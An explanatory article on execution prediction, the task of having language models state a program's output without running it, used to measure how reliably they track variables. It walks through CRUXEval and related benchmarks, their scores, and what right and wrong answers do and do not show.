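# Predicting program execution as a test of how reliably language models track variables

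## What does it mean for a model to predict what a program does?

Execution prediction is the task of reading a program and stating what it does on a given input, without running it. Programming teachers set the same exercise on paper, asking students what a few lines of code will print. Researchers now give it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often use its simplest form, output prediction, which asks only for the final result. Even a short program can change a variable many times before it prints anything, so a correct answer usually requires variable tracking, which means following each variable's value correctly through every change. Researchers therefore use execution prediction to measure how reliably models track variables.

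### State, assignment, loops and traces

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. The Python program below keeps a running total of three numbers and prints the totals.

```
1  total = 0
2  sums = []
3  for n in [4, 1, 3]:
4      total = total + n
5      sums.append(total)
6  print(sums)
```

Line 1 is an assignment. It creates a variable, a name that refers to some piece of stored data, and makes it refer to the number 0. Programmers call the stored data an object, whether it is a number, a word or a list. According to *The Python Memory Model*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, Python first works out the expression to the right of the equals sign, then creates the variable if it does not exist yet, and then makes the variable refer to the result. This order matters in line 4, which is a reassignment and would make no sense as an equation. Python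 adds n to the present value of total and then makes total refer to the sum. The text of line 4 does not show the old value or the new one.

Line 5, by contrast, uses append to add an item to the end of the list that the variable sums refers to. This is called mutation, which means changing an object in place instead of attaching the name to a new one. When two or more names refer to the same object, which programmers call aliasing, a mutation made through one name is visible through all of them.

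Line 3 starts a loop that runs indented lines 4 and 5 three times, once for each item in [4, 1, 3]. Before each pass, Python assigns the next item to n, as if the programmer had written n = 4, n = 1 and n = 3, so the same two lines run with different values each time.

The values of all variables at one moment of a run, together with the objects they refer to, make up the program state. An execution trace is the ordered record of the lines executed and the program state after each:

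| Step | Line | n | total | sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | – | 0 | [] |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | [] |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | [] |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | [4] |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | [4] |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 | [4] |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | [4, 5] |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | [4, 5] |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 | [4, 5] |
| 11 | 5 | 3 | 8 | [4, 5, 8] |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 8 | [4, 5, 8] |

Between steps 11 and 12, Python returns to line 3, where no item remains, and leaves the loop. The program prints [4, 5, 8]. Suppose someone works out the output by eye and on every pass adds n to the 0 from line 1 instead of to the current total. They will answer [4, 1, 3]. This error is a lost update, which means that the person keeps using an old value after the program has changed it. The wrong answer suggests a lost update but doesn't prove one, because someone who simply copied the list from line 3 would give the same answer.

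### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model predicts what a program does by generating text, without running the program. Teaching notes from Calvin University describe this as generation one piece at a time, from left to right, with no way to look ahead. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word, a few digits or a symbol), and the surrounding software picks one. That token joins the text from which the model generates the next one (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). The model can therefore use anything it has written in the rest of its answer, but it has to work out everything else internally.

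In direct prediction, the model answers without writing any intermediate steps. If line 6 of the program above were print(total), a direct answer would be just 8, without the earlier values 4 and 5. In a chain of thought, the model writes out the steps before it answers, for example that total is 4 after the first pass and 5 after the second. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) tried GPT-4 both ways on *CRUXEval*, a test built from 800 short Python functions. They told the model either to give only the output or to reason step by step first. GPT-4's pass@1, the share of problems answered correctly by a single sampled answer, was 63.4% with direct prediction and 81.9% with step-by-step reasoning.

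In 2023, researchers had to ask models for a chain of thought. Models that produce one by default have become mainstream since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many developers now offer a reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. Users can turn this mode up, down or off, so a score in execution prediction means little without knowing which setting produced it.

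### A list that grows while the program reads it

An example from Gu and colleagues' paper shows how much a single wrong answer can contain. They wrote the function by hand as one of ten samples to guide the model that generated the rest of their test. The version below renames one variable and rearranges one subtraction but behaves the same.

```
def f(nums):
    size = len(nums)
    for i in range(1 - size, 0):
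        nums.append(nums[i])
    return nums
```

The function takes a list, nums, and stores its length in size. For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], the length is 5, so the loop runs four times, with i equal to -4, -3, -2 and -1. Each pass appends nums[i] to the end of the list.

The negative numbers are the difficult part. Python counts positions from zero, so nums[0] is the first item, and it counts negative positions from the end, so nums[-1] is the last. According to Python's documentation, a negative i refers to the position given by the length of the list plus i. Each pass of the loop appends an item, which makes the list longer and moves the position for any given negative index one place to the right. Because i also goes up by one, the position the loop reads moves two places each time.

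| Pass | i | Length before | Position read | Value appended | Value at i in the original list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | -3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | -2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | -1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The function returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. On the third and fourth passes, it reads items that it added earlier. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. Its last four values, 6, 1, 3, 1, match the last column of the table, which shows what the loop would have appended if every lookup had used the original list.

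All three wrong values are consistent with the model reading from a list that never received the appended numbers. A single slip would have produced different values. If the model had appended 1 instead of 3 on the second pass and then worked correctly, it would have added 6 and 6, but GPT-4's answer has 3 and 1. The error is also odd because the output is the list itself. After writing the first six numbers, the model had an exact copy of the list as it stood after the first pass, and the correct next value was the third number from the end of that copy.

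Still, the lost update is an inference from the answer, and a model could produce the same nine numbers in other ways. A model that took the loop to run over positions 1 to 4, counted from the front, would get 6, 1, 3, 1 without losing any update, because those positions do not shift when a list grows at the end. So would a model that followed no loop and matched the function to a familiar pattern, "repeat everything after the first item". The output alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, but it does rule out correct tracking of the list and many random slips.

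The example is also dated, since Gu and colleagues queried GPT-4 in October 2023. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested models on considerably longer programs in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. The strongest model setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, gave the right final output for 93.0% of these programs when the input led to a short run and 77.0% when it led to a longer one.

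### Why researchers use the task

Nobody needs a language model to work out what a program does. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, gives the right answer in a fraction of a second, and a model with access to one can use it. Gu and colleagues accept this but argue that a good model of code should still understand what code does, as a strong programmer would. Chen and colleagues give a more practical reason for testing prediction. Coding agents combine a model with software that runs code, returns error messages and manages retries, so an agent's score measures the combination. Execution prediction with all tools switched off measures what the model can work out before any code has run.

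The task is attractive as a measurement because running the program in an interpreter gives the correct answer without relying on a human grader's judgment, provided that the program gives the same result every time. Each intermediate step also has a correct value. Gu and colleagues note that this lets a researcher find the step at which a chain of thought goes wrong, which is much harder with an essay or a legal argument.

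New questions are also easy to generate, which helps because a model may have been trained on published ones. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes TraceEval, a benchmark in which a model must predict a program's trace. An automatic pipeline produced 94,000 candidate tasks, and the developers removed programs with random or unpredictable behaviour and those that demand heavy calculation, such as cryptographic functions. They then ran three models on the rest, dropped the tasks on which all three scored close to zero, and kept the 75 hardest in each of 14 programming languages, 1,050 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced only 5.6% of the traces exactly. The score is this low partly because the developers chose tasks on which other models had done badly, so it also shows how much control a test's designer has over its difficulty.

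The length of the execution is just as easy to adjust. Chen and colleagues keep the program identical and change only its input. In one of their cases, the short input takes the program through its loop five times and the long input 1,002 times. Few other tests of reasoning allow nearly this much control over length. Chen and colleagues point out that the control is still imperfect, because a longer input usually also brings larger numbers and different branches of the program.

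### The origin of the task: "Learning to Execute"

The idea predates current language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a neural network to read short Python programs and write what they print. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. It had about 2.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It read each program and wrote its answer one character at a time. Before training, it had no information about what any character meant, such as that "+" stands for addition or that 7 follows 6.

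A network that reads a program once, with limited memory, cannot execute arbitrary programs. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore used only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass. These could contain addition, subtraction, multiplication, assignments, if-statements and loops, but no loop inside another loop, and each ended by printing one whole number. A typical program starts with j at 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. They controlled the difficulty through "length", the number of digits in the numbers, and "nesting", the number of operations combined.

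The main finding was that the network could learn the task to a useful degree, but only with training examples in the right order. The usual curriculum, which starts with easy programs and moves gradually to harder ones, sometimes gave worse results than training on hard programs from the start. Mixing these steadily harder programs with programs of every difficulty worked best. This mix beat training without a curriculum at every level of program length and nesting, and it brought the network to 99% accuracy on a separate task of adding two nine-digit numbers. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network trained only on easy cases spreads them over its whole memory and then has to rearrange everything when harder ones arrive, but they did not test this explanation directly.

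These accuracies count single characters of the answer, and for each character the network received the correct preceding ones, a procedure known as teacher forcing. The network got whole answers right less often. For a program that adds 4729 ten times to 1079, the correct output is 48369, but the best-trained network gave 48009, with only the third and fourth digits wrong. In many of the printed test cases that the network got entirely right under every training scheme, the answer already appears in the program as a number, so copying it is enough.

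Models can now handle far more complex programs than these. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's Code World Model reached 87.3% on CRUXEval's output prediction when it wrote out the full trace. But the doubts that Zaremba and Sutskever raised about their own result also apply to the newer tests. They argued that perfect prediction requires a complete understanding of every operation, but a good score does not. A network that adds each pair of digits separately and ignores the carry will often be right, and so will one that has memorised the sums of all two-digit numbers. They did not know how heavily their network relied on such methods. Finding out would require testing it on programs very different from those in its training, but their test programs came from the same distribution as the training programs.

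## How was CRUXEval built, and what do its scores show?

Each of CRUXEval's 800 functions comes with one input and the output that Python returns for it. A language model wrote both the functions and the inputs. Gu and colleagues struggled to invent programs that GPT-4 would get completely wrong, but it often failed on random programs of ordinary difficulty. They therefore used the model to generate a very large number of programs and filtered out the unsuitable ones.

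### From library functions to 800 problems

Code Llama 34B, an open model for code from Meta with 34 billion parameters, wrote the programs. In each prompt, Gu and colleagues named one function from Python's standard library, such as str.zfill, which adds zeros to the front of a string (a piece of text). They asked the model for a new function that uses the named one, plus five test inputs. They used 69 library functions: 47 for strings, 11 for lists and 11 for dictionaries, which store each value under a key.

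Each prompt also showed two of the ten handwritten samples, one about strings and one about lists, which gives 25 possible pairs. With a single pair, the model soon repeated itself, and about 60,000 attempts produced only around 5,000 different functions. Using all 25 pairs, Gu and colleagues collected about 102,000 functions and 489,306 inputs, and ran the functions to get the correct outputs. They then applied three sets of filters:

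- The function's text had to be 75 to 300 characters long, contain no syntax errors and use all of the function's arguments.
- The run had to finish within two seconds and without an error. It could not involve decimals, ordinary division or exponentials. Any other whole-number operation needed at least one number no larger than 3, so 845 + 2 was acceptable but 845 + 367 was not. String and list operations needed at least one argument of length 3 or less.
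- The function could not import other code, behave randomly or affect anything outside itself.

Gu and colleagues picked 800 functions at random from those that passed the filters, each 3 to 13 lines long. They wanted problems that, by their own estimate, a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes. The filters remove most of the arithmetic, so a wrong answer is less likely to be a miscalculation, but the problems still require knowledge of library functions. Some of the hardest problems for the models used less common functions such as str.maketrans and str.rfind, and a model that can't predict what these do will fail however well it tracks variables.

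The scores also depend on which model writes the problems. In an early trial with looser filters, Code Llama 34B predicted 25.4% of outputs correctly on problems it had written and 50.7% on problems from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Gu and colleagues found no sign that Code Llama had an advantage on its own problems, which had been their worry. They think GPT-3.5's problems were easier because its inputs were more predictable, such as "abcde" instead of "mai2!".

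### Predicting outputs and predicting inputs

Each function gives rise to two tasks. One is output prediction. In the other, input prediction, the model sees the function and the result and must find an input that leads to it. Gu and colleagues illustrate both with this function:

```
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

rstrip("a") removes all consecutive a's from the end of a string. For the input "xxxxaaee", the first line of the body removes nothing, because the string ends in "e". The second line removes both e's, so the correct output is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", the result of removing the e's first and the a's second. On the input task, it had to find a string that produces "xxxxaa" and correctly gave "xxxxaae".

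A program grades each answer by inserting it into a line of Python such as `assert f("xxxxaaee") == "xxxx"` and running that line, which raises an error if the two sides differ. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect the grade, since Python treats `'xxxxaa'` and `"xxxxaa"` as equal. This method also makes input prediction easy to grade, because many inputs can be correct and the program accepts any that produces the given output.

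Models that are good at predicting outputs tend to be good at predicting inputs too. But Gu and colleagues found little or no correlation between how hard a problem's output is to predict and how hard its input is. Output prediction tests variable tracking more directly because the model has to follow the program forwards. With input prediction, a model can sometimes find a suitable input from a general idea of what the function does.

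### The first scores and their margin of error

Gu and colleagues tested twenty models in 2023. The table gives pass@1 with direct prediction for some of them.

| Model | Parameters | Output prediction | Input prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not public | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder Instruct | 33 billion | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| WizardCoder | 34 billion | 41.2% | 42.8% |
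| Code Llama | 34 billion | 41.1% | 46.5% |
| Phind v2 | 34 billion | 38.3% | 47.9% |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 23.3% | 13.9% |

The CRUXEval website lists Code Llama 34B at 44% on output prediction, but the paper reports 44.0% for DeepSeek Coder Instruct, the best of the open models. These scores are old and now mainly of interest because every open model failed on more than half of these very short programs when it had to answer immediately.

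A different selection of 800 problems would have given each model a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that gets a share p of n problems right, it is about √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.7 percentage points for a score of 41% on 800 problems. Gu and colleagues estimated it at about 1.5 points by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random sets from the available problems and recalculating the score for each set. Their figure is lower partly because they sampled many answers per problem. A problem that a model gets right half the time then counts as 0.5, and such scores vary less than zeros and ones. The randomness of the sampled answers added only about 0.2 points.

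An error of 1.5 points means a score of 41% is compatible with a range of about 38% to 44%. Phind's lead over Code Llama on input prediction, 47.9% against 46.5%, is therefore too small to show which model is better. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the noise, since problems that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. On output prediction, DeepSeek Coder 33B's base model led Code Llama 34B by only 2.5 points, but Gu and colleagues estimate a probability above 97.5% that it is really better.

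Scores on smaller subsets are less precise. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports direct-prediction scores on 200 of the 800 problems, where the formula gives an error of about 3.5 points. A version of DeepSeek-Coder with about 7 billion parameters scored 45.5% on that subset, while Gu and colleagues reported 39.8% for the 6.7-billion-parameter base model on all 800 problems. The choice of problems could easily explain a gap of this size.

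### Better at writing code, but no better at predicting it

When CRUXEval appeared, the usual test for code models was HumanEval, 164 problems in which the model writes a short Python function from a description. Several groups had raised their models' HumanEval scores through distillation, or training a model on text produced by a stronger one, in this case GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether these models had also become better at working out what code does.

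Higher HumanEval scores mostly did not carry over to CRUXEval. WizardCoder 34B, which was built on Code Llama 34B, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for Code Llama. On CRUXEval's output prediction, the two were nearly level at 41.2% and 41.1%, and WizardCoder was worse at input prediction. Phi-1 beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but had the lowest output prediction score of all the models tested. Gu and colleagues suggest that distillation for one task may not have taught the models other kinds of reasoning about code.

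But among base models, which had no such extra training, those with higher HumanEval scores also tended to do better on CRUXEval. It's unclear how strong this link is, since Gu and colleagues call it "weak" in one place and "reasonably strong" in another. They also took the HumanEval scores from other publications without rerunning the tests. Still, WizardCoder gained almost 20 points on HumanEval and none on CRUXEval, so a high score for writing code is poor evidence that a model tracks variables well.

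### Does the test still separate strong models?

Scores have risen a lot since 2023, mainly in models that write out their reasoning. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two open reasoning models on all 800 output problems. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 82.63%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.13%. Both are above the 81.9% that GPT-4 scored with a chain of thought in 2023.

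DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.13%, getting only 47 problems wrong. R1 dates from early 2025, so current models may well do better. CRUXEval is no longer a good way to rank the strongest reasoning models, because their scores would be too close together. Scores of 95% and 97% differ by 16 problems, and with a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points for each score, a single comparison could barely establish which model is better. CRUXEval can still distinguish R1 from QwQ, which are 92 problems apart, and it can show the effect of a change in setting. A score of 94% doesn't mean that variable tracking is solved, because these functions are at most 13 lines long. Even the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol made frequent errors on the longer runs in Chen and colleagues' test.

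Fang and colleagues made the problems harder by chaining them, so that the output of one function becomes the input of the next.

| Functions in the chain | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.13% | 82.63% |
| 2 | 79.13% | 74.50% |
| 3 | 79.25% | 72.38% |

Chained functions evidently don't behave like a series of separate problems. If a model had the same chance of error on each function, and any error spoiled the final answer, R1 would score about 89% on two functions and 83% on three, but it did worse. QwQ would score about 68% and 56%, but it did better.

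One of Fang and colleagues' examples shows that chaining functions can discard information and make the answer easier to guess. The first function returns "space" if the text contains only spaces and "no" otherwise. The second replaces some letters and counts how often each resulting letter occurs. Whatever the input, the chain can return only [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] or [1, 1], so a model that traces the code carelessly still has a good chance of being right. This may help explain QwQ's better-than-expected scores, but it can't explain why R1's score fell so far. The number of steps alone doesn't explain that fall either, because adding the third function didn't lower R1's score.

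### The same programs in 19 languages

CRUXEval covers only Python. In *CRUXEVAL-X*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) translated its functions into 18 other languages, including Java, C++ and Rust. Many of these languages, unlike Python, require the programmer to declare each variable's type, such as number or string. The researchers therefore worked out the types from the test cases and used them to translate the first line of each function. They then translated the test cases by fixed rules. Finally, they used language models to translate the function bodies, ran the translations against the tests, and had the models repair failed attempts using the error messages.

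This produced more than 600 working functions for each language, but at first only 333 problems worked in all of them. Some failures came from small differences between languages, such as Julia counting list positions from one instead of zero. Further attempts with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised the shared total to 462, and Xu and colleagues corrected another 38 by hand to complete the 500-problem benchmark.

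GPT-4o's output scores ranged from 70.8% in Racket to 77.6% in JavaScript, with 75.4% in Python, a narrow range for languages with such different syntax. Models trained only on Python still predicted 16% to 26% of outputs correctly in the other languages, compared with 25.6% in Python. Much of what a model needs for this task seems to carry over between languages.

However, the result doesn't show that variable tracking is what carries over between languages. A model that guesses outputs from familiar names and patterns could also do so in several languages, since the translations keep the same inputs and outputs. The 500 problems are also limited to those that language models could translate into every language with a little help, so programs that depend on the peculiarities of one language are probably missing.

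### Newer problems

CRUXEval's 800 problems have been public since early 2024, so any model trained after that may have seen them with their answers, which researchers call contamination. Gu and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in Code Llama by renaming the variables to x0, x1 and so on. Its output scores fell by only 2.0 to 2.4 points, depending on the size of the model. This suggests that Code Llama had not relied much on memorisation, but it was released before CRUXEval, so the result is not evidence about later models.

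*LiveCodeBench* (2024) deals with contamination by adding new problems over time, so researchers can test a model on problems that appeared after its training data ended. It tests execution prediction as well as code writing. Because the problems change, scores from different periods are not directly comparable. Anyone can also address contamination by using Gu and colleagues' recipe to generate a fresh set of 800 functions.

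### Predicting a run and then changing it

In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) argue that following one run of a program is too narrow a test. Their benchmark, DexBench, pairs two tasks for each program. The following function, which is not from the benchmark, illustrates both tasks.

```
1  def f(text):
2      count = 0
3      for ch in text:
4          if ch == "a":
5              count = count + 1
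6          if count == 3:
7              return "many"
8      return "few"
```

For the input "panda", Python runs every line of the body except line 7, because the count only reaches 2. In the first task, the model must list exactly the lines that run. In the second, it must change the input so that the program reaches a part it skipped. Here "pandaa" would work. The model gets credit only if it solves both tasks.

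DexBench has 445 such pairs. Of these, 298 use functions from CRUXEval, 100 use programs from HumanEval, and 47 come from PythonSaga, a collection with more deeply nested and recursive programs. Hasanov and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows results for five of them on the CRUXEval functions, with one attempt per task. The last column is the product of the first two scores, which is the expected joint score if success on the two tasks were independent.

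| Model | Lines that run | Changed input | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Grok-4 Reasoning | 85.6% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

The joint score is stricter than the two separate scores but adds little information to them, although Hasanov and colleagues regard it as a better measure of whether a model understands how a program runs. The last two columns differ by less than 2.5 points for all 13 models, so knowing that a model solved one task for a given program barely helps predict whether it will solve the other. If both tasks drew on a single understanding of each program, a model would tend to solve both or neither, and the joint score would be clearly higher than the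 product.

This may be partly because many failures have little to do with following the program. Hasanov and colleagues read the closed models' reasoning and found that errors in the first task came mainly from misread instructions, skipped or invented lines, and empty answers. Such errors may also help explain why QwQ-32B predicted 82.63% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly in Fang and colleagues' test but listed the right lines for only 20.1% of the CRUXEval functions in DexBench.

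The first task is also less sensitive to variable values than output prediction, because a mistake in a variable shows up only if it changes which lines run. With "panda", a model that wrongly calculates a final count of 1 will still list the right lines, since any total below 3 leads to the same result.

DexBench still separates strong models, especially on its harder programs. On PythonSaga, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.3% of the pairs and GPT-5 Mini solved 29.8%. Most of the difficulty there is in listing the lines, since both models changed the input successfully more than 80% of the time. With only 47 programs, though, the standard error is around 7 points.

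### Why not just run the code?

Gu and colleagues accept the objection that a model with an interpreter can run the program, which is enough for anyone who only needs the output. The objection less clearly applies to finding an input, because an interpreter can check a proposed input but can't suggest one. However, tools called fuzzers can search for inputs by making random changes and tracking which lines run. Prediction is most useful when the code can't be run, for example because a function is half-written or its data is missing.

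None of this makes the task a worse measure of variable tracking, because a model's score would no longer depend on whether it can track the variables' values if it could use an interpreter.

Gu and colleagues reply that a good code model should still understand what code does. This stronger claim treats execution prediction as part of being good at code in general. Their results give it mixed support. Among base models, the link between HumanEval and CRUXEval scores fits the claim, but larger models and better training data could raise both scores without one ability depending on the other. WizardCoder's results count against the claim, unless its HumanEval score overstates how good it is at code. Training a model to predict execution and checking whether it then writes better programs would be a more direct test, but Gu and colleagues left that question open.

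## Does a right or wrong answer show whether the model tracked the variables?

Variable tracking is only one part of predicting an output. The model also has to read the code correctly, know what each operation does, carry it out, and write the result in the requested form. It can have every variable right and still give a wrong answer because it misjudges how a string ends. It can also give a right answer without following the code, because it recognises a familiar function.

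### Wrong answers where no variable changed

Some of GPT-4's mistakes on CRUXEval were very stable. Gu and colleagues had the model answer each problem ten times with a chain of thought, and on 54 of the 800 output problems it was wrong every time. These failures are useful for diagnosis because a random slip would rarely repeat ten times. One of them involves this function:

```
def f(text, suffix):
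    if suffix == '':
        suffix = None
    return text.endswith(suffix)
```

For the inputs 'uMeGndkGh' and 'kG', the function checks whether the first string ends with the second. It doesn't, so the correct output is False, but GPT-4 answered True. The only line that could change a variable is `suffix = None`, and Python skips it because the suffix isn't empty. GPT-4 therefore had no changing value to track, and its mistake was in judging how the string ends. Models read text in tokens rather than single letters, and Gu and colleagues suspect that this contributed to GPT-4's errors on six other simple string tasks.

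In another persistent failure, the function also leaves its variable, `num`, unchanged. It returns 'Half Life' if `0 < num < 1000` and `num` is not 6174, and 'Not found' otherwise. The input was 6173, so the correct answer was 'Not found', but GPT-4 answered 'Half Life'. It may have got the comparison wrong, or it may have checked only that 6173 differs from 6174. The model still failed when Gu and colleagues split the condition into two simpler comparisons and, separately, when they changed the returned strings.

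In a third case, the function returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`, where prefix is 'hymi' and s is 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf'. This call removes the second argument from the start of the first. Since 'hymi' doesn't start with the longer string, the call returns 'hymi' unchanged. GPT-4 instead removed 'hymi' from the longer string. Gu and colleagues think the variable name "prefix" may have misled it. GPT-4 may also not have known the order of the arguments, which would be a gap in its knowledge of the library.

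Gu and colleagues also tried a scratchpad, a written record of intermediate program states, on failures of this kind, and GPT-4 failed in the same way. We would expect this if tracking wasn't the problem, because writing down the variables doesn't help a model that already has their values right.

### A wrong answer that does look like lost state

On 22 problems, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts at both the output and the input. Gu and colleagues checked these by hand and found that most were simple. Two required counting to around 30, and two required following several steps of a loop. This is one of the loop problems, rewritten with clearer names but the same behaviour:

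```
def f(items):
    size = len(items)
    for start in range(size // 2):
        left = start
        right = size - start - 1
        while left < right:
            items[left], items[right] = items[right], items[left]
            left = left + 1
            right = right - 1
    return items
```

The inner loop reverses part of the list by swapping items from the outside inwards. Each pass of the outer loop shortens that part by one item at each end.

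| Pass of the outer loop | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | [16, 14, 12, 7, 9, 11] |
| 1 | [11, 9, 7, 12, 14, 16] |
| 2 | [11, 14, 12, 7, 9, 16] |
| 3 | [11, 14, 7, 12, 9, 16] |

GPT-4 answered [11, 9, 7, 12, 14, 16], which is the list after the first pass. Either it lost all later updates, or it treated the function as a list reversal because the code swaps items from both ends. Either way, it failed to follow the list through the program, so this error, unlike the suffix error, counts against its variable tracking.

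Gu and colleagues examined only 22 of the 54 persistent failures by hand, so the total number of tracking errors is unknown. CRUXEval contains little difficult arithmetic, but the examples show that comparisons, counting and string handling can still cause errors.

### When the requested format rules out the right answer

Newer models make far fewer mistakes like these, but they can still fail for reasons unrelated to tracking. Some inputs crash a program with an exception, a named error such as IndexError, which Python raises when code tries to read a list item that doesn't exist. The correct prediction is then the exception, but CRUXEval's standard prompt calls for a value and doesn't mention exceptions.

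In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) altered CRUXEval's inputs and collected 834 cases in which the program crashed. They tested three commercial models, first with the standard prompt and then with an added instruction to give the exception if there is one and an example of such an answer. The table shows how often each model named the right exception.

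| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.2 can usually tell when a program will crash if the prompt makes clear that a crash is an acceptable answer. Its results with the standard prompt alone could make it seem unable to. Telling it instead to pay close attention to the type and value of every variable raised its score by less than one point. So most of its errors came from the form of the question, though that doesn't explain the roughly 19% of crashes it still got wrong with the better prompt.

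### Right answers from a familiar program

Right answers are no easier to interpret. The suffix and 6173 problems each have only two possible outputs, and Gu and colleagues note that other models sometimes got them right where GPT-4 never did. A coin toss would also be right half the time. Guessing is less of a problem when the output is a long list, but a model may still know the answer from having seen similar programs. Consider this function, which is not from any of the studies:

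```
def largest(nums):
    best = nums[0]
    for n in nums:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For [4, 1, 3], the function returns 4. A model can get this right from the function's name alone, or because its training data included many similar loops. Changing `>` to `<` makes the function return the smallest number, 1. A model that still answers 4 has given the answer to the familiar version.

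Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, used this idea to test ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. For each program, they tried every possible small edit from a fixed list, such as replacing + with - or 1 with 0. They discarded edits that made the program crash or left its output unchanged. From the rest, they chose the edit that least changed which lines ran, so that the altered program would be about as difficult as the original. They then counted how often a model gave the original program's output for the altered program, an error they call reversion.

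They applied the test to two kinds of list-processing programs. GPT-4o wrote 112 common functions, such as searching and sorting. Another 100 programs were random combinations of basic operations, so they do nothing recognisable. Each program had three inputs, and every model could reason in writing before answering.

| Model | Common: original | Common: altered | Common: reversion | Random: original | Random: altered |
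|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder's 91.7% score on common functions is weak evidence that it can follow code. A single edit cut its score to 37.3%, and most of its wrong answers were the outputs of the original functions. The edits had almost no effect on its accuracy on the random programs, so they didn't make programs harder in general. Its accuracy on the unedited common functions also stayed high as the functions got longer, whereas a model working through them line by line would probably make more errors on longer ones.

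The three reasoning models at the bottom of the table almost never reverted, but they apparently still distinguished familiar programs from edited ones. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues showed each model both versions and asked it to choose the one it was more confident about, without saying that one was an edit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time for common functions but only about half the time for random programs. Its answers were correct whichever version it chose, so a model can favour familiar code without relying on familiarity to answer correctly.

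Reversion shows that the answer belongs to another program, but the model may have tracked that program's variables correctly. If a model misreads `<` as `>` in the example above and then follows `best` through the loop without error, it will answer 4.

### Right answers with faulty explanations

Reading the model's explanation is another way to check a right answer. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked small open models to predict the outputs of 479 programs from LiveCodeBench and explain their answers. If a model was wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. Two models could be given only one attempt. Experts then judged the reasoning behind each correct answer. The table shows five of the six models in the first version of the study.

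| Model | Correct | Share of correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.0% | 12.8% |
| SemCoder 7B (one attempt) | 48.0% | 16.1% |
| GraniteCode 8B | 34.0% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B (one attempt) | 32.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.1% | 60.9% |

Llama 3.2 was right on 41.1% of the programs, but its reasoning was also sound on only about 16% of them. The models in the table are small. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska later extended the study to nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which had the best accuracy and reasoning, so the high shares in the table shouldn't be applied to the strongest models.

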